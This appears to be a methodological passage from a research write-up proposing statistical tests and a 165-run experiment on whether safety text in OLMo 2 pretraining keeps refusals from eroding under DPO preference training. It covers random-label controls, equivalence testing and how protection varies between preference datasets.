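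Training on random labels would test whether the preferences matter at all. The web-text model lost 17 or 18 points in arithmetic training without any preference labels, so a large loss with random labels is quite possible. But the updates from different pairs would partly cancel out, so the model might move less than it would with the real labels. This comparison should therefore also be between models that have moved the same distance.

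The opposite test is to train on pairs in which refusals win. Using HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF would make the comparison uneven because both are among the sources of the safety text, so the safety-text model would already have seen some of the material and the web-text model would not. The method Movva and colleagues used on a reward model would avoid this problem by swapping the labels on Arena pairs in which a refusal lost, while keeping the prompts and answers the same.

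If this training makes both models refuse more, a smaller increase in the safety-text model would suggest that its refusals are harder to change in general. A larger increase would suggest that the safety text makes it lean towards refusing, which would fit its higher rate of over-refusal in OLMo 2. The test needs prompts that the models don't already refuse, since both start with average refusal rates near 90% on the existing test sets.

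### Combining every window with every dataset

Lu and colleagues trained only the web-text and safety-text models on Arena votes. They did not do this for the other four windows, including the synthetic educational text, which gave partial protection under UltraFeedback.

The missing result on a second preference dataset could change the explanation for the protection. UltraFeedback and synthetic teaching material both contain a lot of machine-written explanation, so the educational text may protect refusals only when the preference data resembles it. If it also protected them with Arena votes, a more general explanation would be more likely. Mathematics and normative text, which gave little or no protection under UltraFeedback, might also protect refusals better with another dataset.

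### Repeating the pretraining windows

Lu and colleagues appear to have trained each main window only once, so the error bars from their three seeds don't include variation from the sample of web text used or the order in which the model saw it. Either could change how many refusals a model loses.

Suppose that erosion varies with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ between repeats of the same window, and with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ between later seeds. With $W$ runs of each window and $S$ later seeds for each run, the variance of the estimated protection is

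$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{2\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{2\sigma_s^2}{WS}.$$

Adding seeds shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma_w$ were 2 points, a single run of each window would give a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many seeds followed. The 2.3 points of protection with Arena would then be indistinguishable from chance, while the 8.2 points with UltraFeedback would still stand out. $\sigma_w$ is unknown, and a single run per window is not enough to estimate it.

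A fluke is less likely because the safety text also helped in the separate models the researchers trained for the single-pass, order and Pythia experiments. The web-text model does not seem to have been unusually fragile either, since the models trained on filtered web text and mathematics did no better. These results are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Showing that the models start level

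After SFT, a test of the difference between the web-text and safety-text models gave $p = 0.069$. Lu and colleagues treat the two models as matching because this is above 0.05. But with three seeds, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

An equivalence test requires positive evidence of a match. The researchers first choose the largest starting difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the actual difference lies within that margin. The p-value and the 1.3-point gap imply an interval of about 0.2 to 2.4 points, so the two models would pass with a margin of 3 points and fail with a margin of 2.

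A 3-point margin may be acceptable for the UltraFeedback result, but it is larger than the entire protection with Arena, where a 1-point margin would be more suitable. If the true gap is 1.3 points, more seeds would not help the models meet that margin, so the researchers would have to bring the starting rates closer together. They could save several checkpoints during SFT and pick a pair with nearly equal refusal rates. They should choose the pair using one set of prompts and confirm the match on another, in case the rates matched by chance.

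### Estimating how protection varies between datasets

The question of whether protection generalises can be written as a statistical model. Let $v$ be the pretraining window, $d$ the preference dataset and $r$ an independent training run. Erosion is then

$$E_{vdr} = \mu + a_v + g_d + c_{vd} + u_{vr} + \varepsilon_{vdr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_v$ is the effect of the window, $g_d$ is the effect of the dataset, and the interaction $c_{vd}$ is any extra effect of a particular window with a particular dataset. Chance variation in a training run, $u_{vr}$, affects every DPO run that starts from it, and $\varepsilon_{vdr}$ is the remaining noise.

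The expected protection from the safety text on dataset $d$ is

$$P_d = (a_{\text{web}} - a_{\text{safety}}) + (c_{\text{web},d} - c_{\text{safety},d}) = \bar P + q_d.$$

$\bar P$ is the average protection over all datasets of the kind being studied, and $q_d$ is the difference between protection on dataset $d$ and that average. The standard deviation of $q_d$, written $\tau$, measures how much protection varies between datasets. If $\tau$ is small compared with $\bar P$, a developer can expect protection on a new dataset. If $\tau$ is large, the safety text could make refusals less durable on some datasets even though it helps on average.

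Movva and colleagues used a similar model to study how annotators differ. People who labelled the Community Alignment data generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but the model estimated that 18% had the opposite preference. An average effect across datasets could similarly hide datasets that are exceptions.

Two datasets are too few to estimate $\tau$ reliably, because they provide only one difference. Protection differed by 5.9 points between UltraFeedback and Arena, so the estimate of $\tau$ is 4.2 points. The usual 95% interval runs from about 2 points to more than 130, too wide to be useful for a quantity measured in percentage points. Additional seeds would measure protection on these two datasets more precisely but would not show how well it holds on a third. With six datasets, the interval would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, assuming the six are a fair sample of the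 datasets developers use.

Part of the 5.9-point difference also comes from the unequal training doses, so even the single difference does not describe the datasets alone.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. It is large in percentage points but almost zero in the share of refusals lost. In log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the refusal rate, protection with UltraFeedback is about twice that with Arena, compared with almost four times in percentage points. Log-odds suit refusal rates because they account for the limits at 0% and 100%, and researchers can fit a log-odds model to the individual prompts. They should choose the scale before they see the results, or they could pick whichever one makes the datasets agree.

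### A study with 165 training runs

Such a study is feasible with the same 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, starting from its 49-billion-token checkpoint. It could compare three windows, one each of web text, safety text and synthetic educational text.

| Stage | Runs | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining window | 15 | Three windows, five independent runs each |
| SFT | 15 | One run from each window model, with a new seed every time |
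| DPO | 135 | Each of the 15 SFT checkpoints on nine sets of preference pairs |
| Total | 165 | |

Six of the nine preference sets would be different datasets: UltraFeedback, the 2023 Arena release, AlpacaFarm with GPT-4 labels, StackExchange, SHP-2 and the Tulu 3 preference data. The other three would be altered versions of the Arena data: one with AI labels, one with random labels, and one with the labels swapped where a refusal lost. SHP-2 includes some StackExchange material, so the researchers should use only its Reddit part. They should also remove any prompts that appear in more than one dataset or in the safety text.

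Every set would contain 19,200 pairs, which the smallest of the six datasets can only just supply. Three passes at 128 pairs per step would take 450 steps, close to the length of the original UltraFeedback run. Frequent checkpoints would allow comparisons at equal KL divergence without extra training. The tests should include harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, to distinguish protection from a general tendency to refuse.

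The test would need a modest amount of computation. The 15 windows would need 7.5 billion tokens, about 15% of the number already used to train the starting checkpoint. Ivison and colleagues report that DPO training of a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took nine hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. If computation scales with model size and the number of pairs processed, all 135 DPO runs together would need about as much as three or four of theirs.

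Repeating every stage five times is more useful than pretraining once and repeating only the later stages with many seeds, because it also captures chance variation from pretraining. If erosion averaged over the datasets varied by 2 points between runs of the same window, the study would measure average protection on those six datasets to within about 3 points. It could then detect an effect as large as the 8.2 points found with UltraFeedback, but not one as small as the 2.3 points found with Arena.

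Predicting the result on a new dataset is harder. Suppose the average protection is 8 points, with a standard deviation of 3 between datasets. The 95% prediction interval for a seventh dataset would then run from about −1 to 17 points. The study could show that the safety text usually protects refusals, but a developer would still need to test it on their own preference data.
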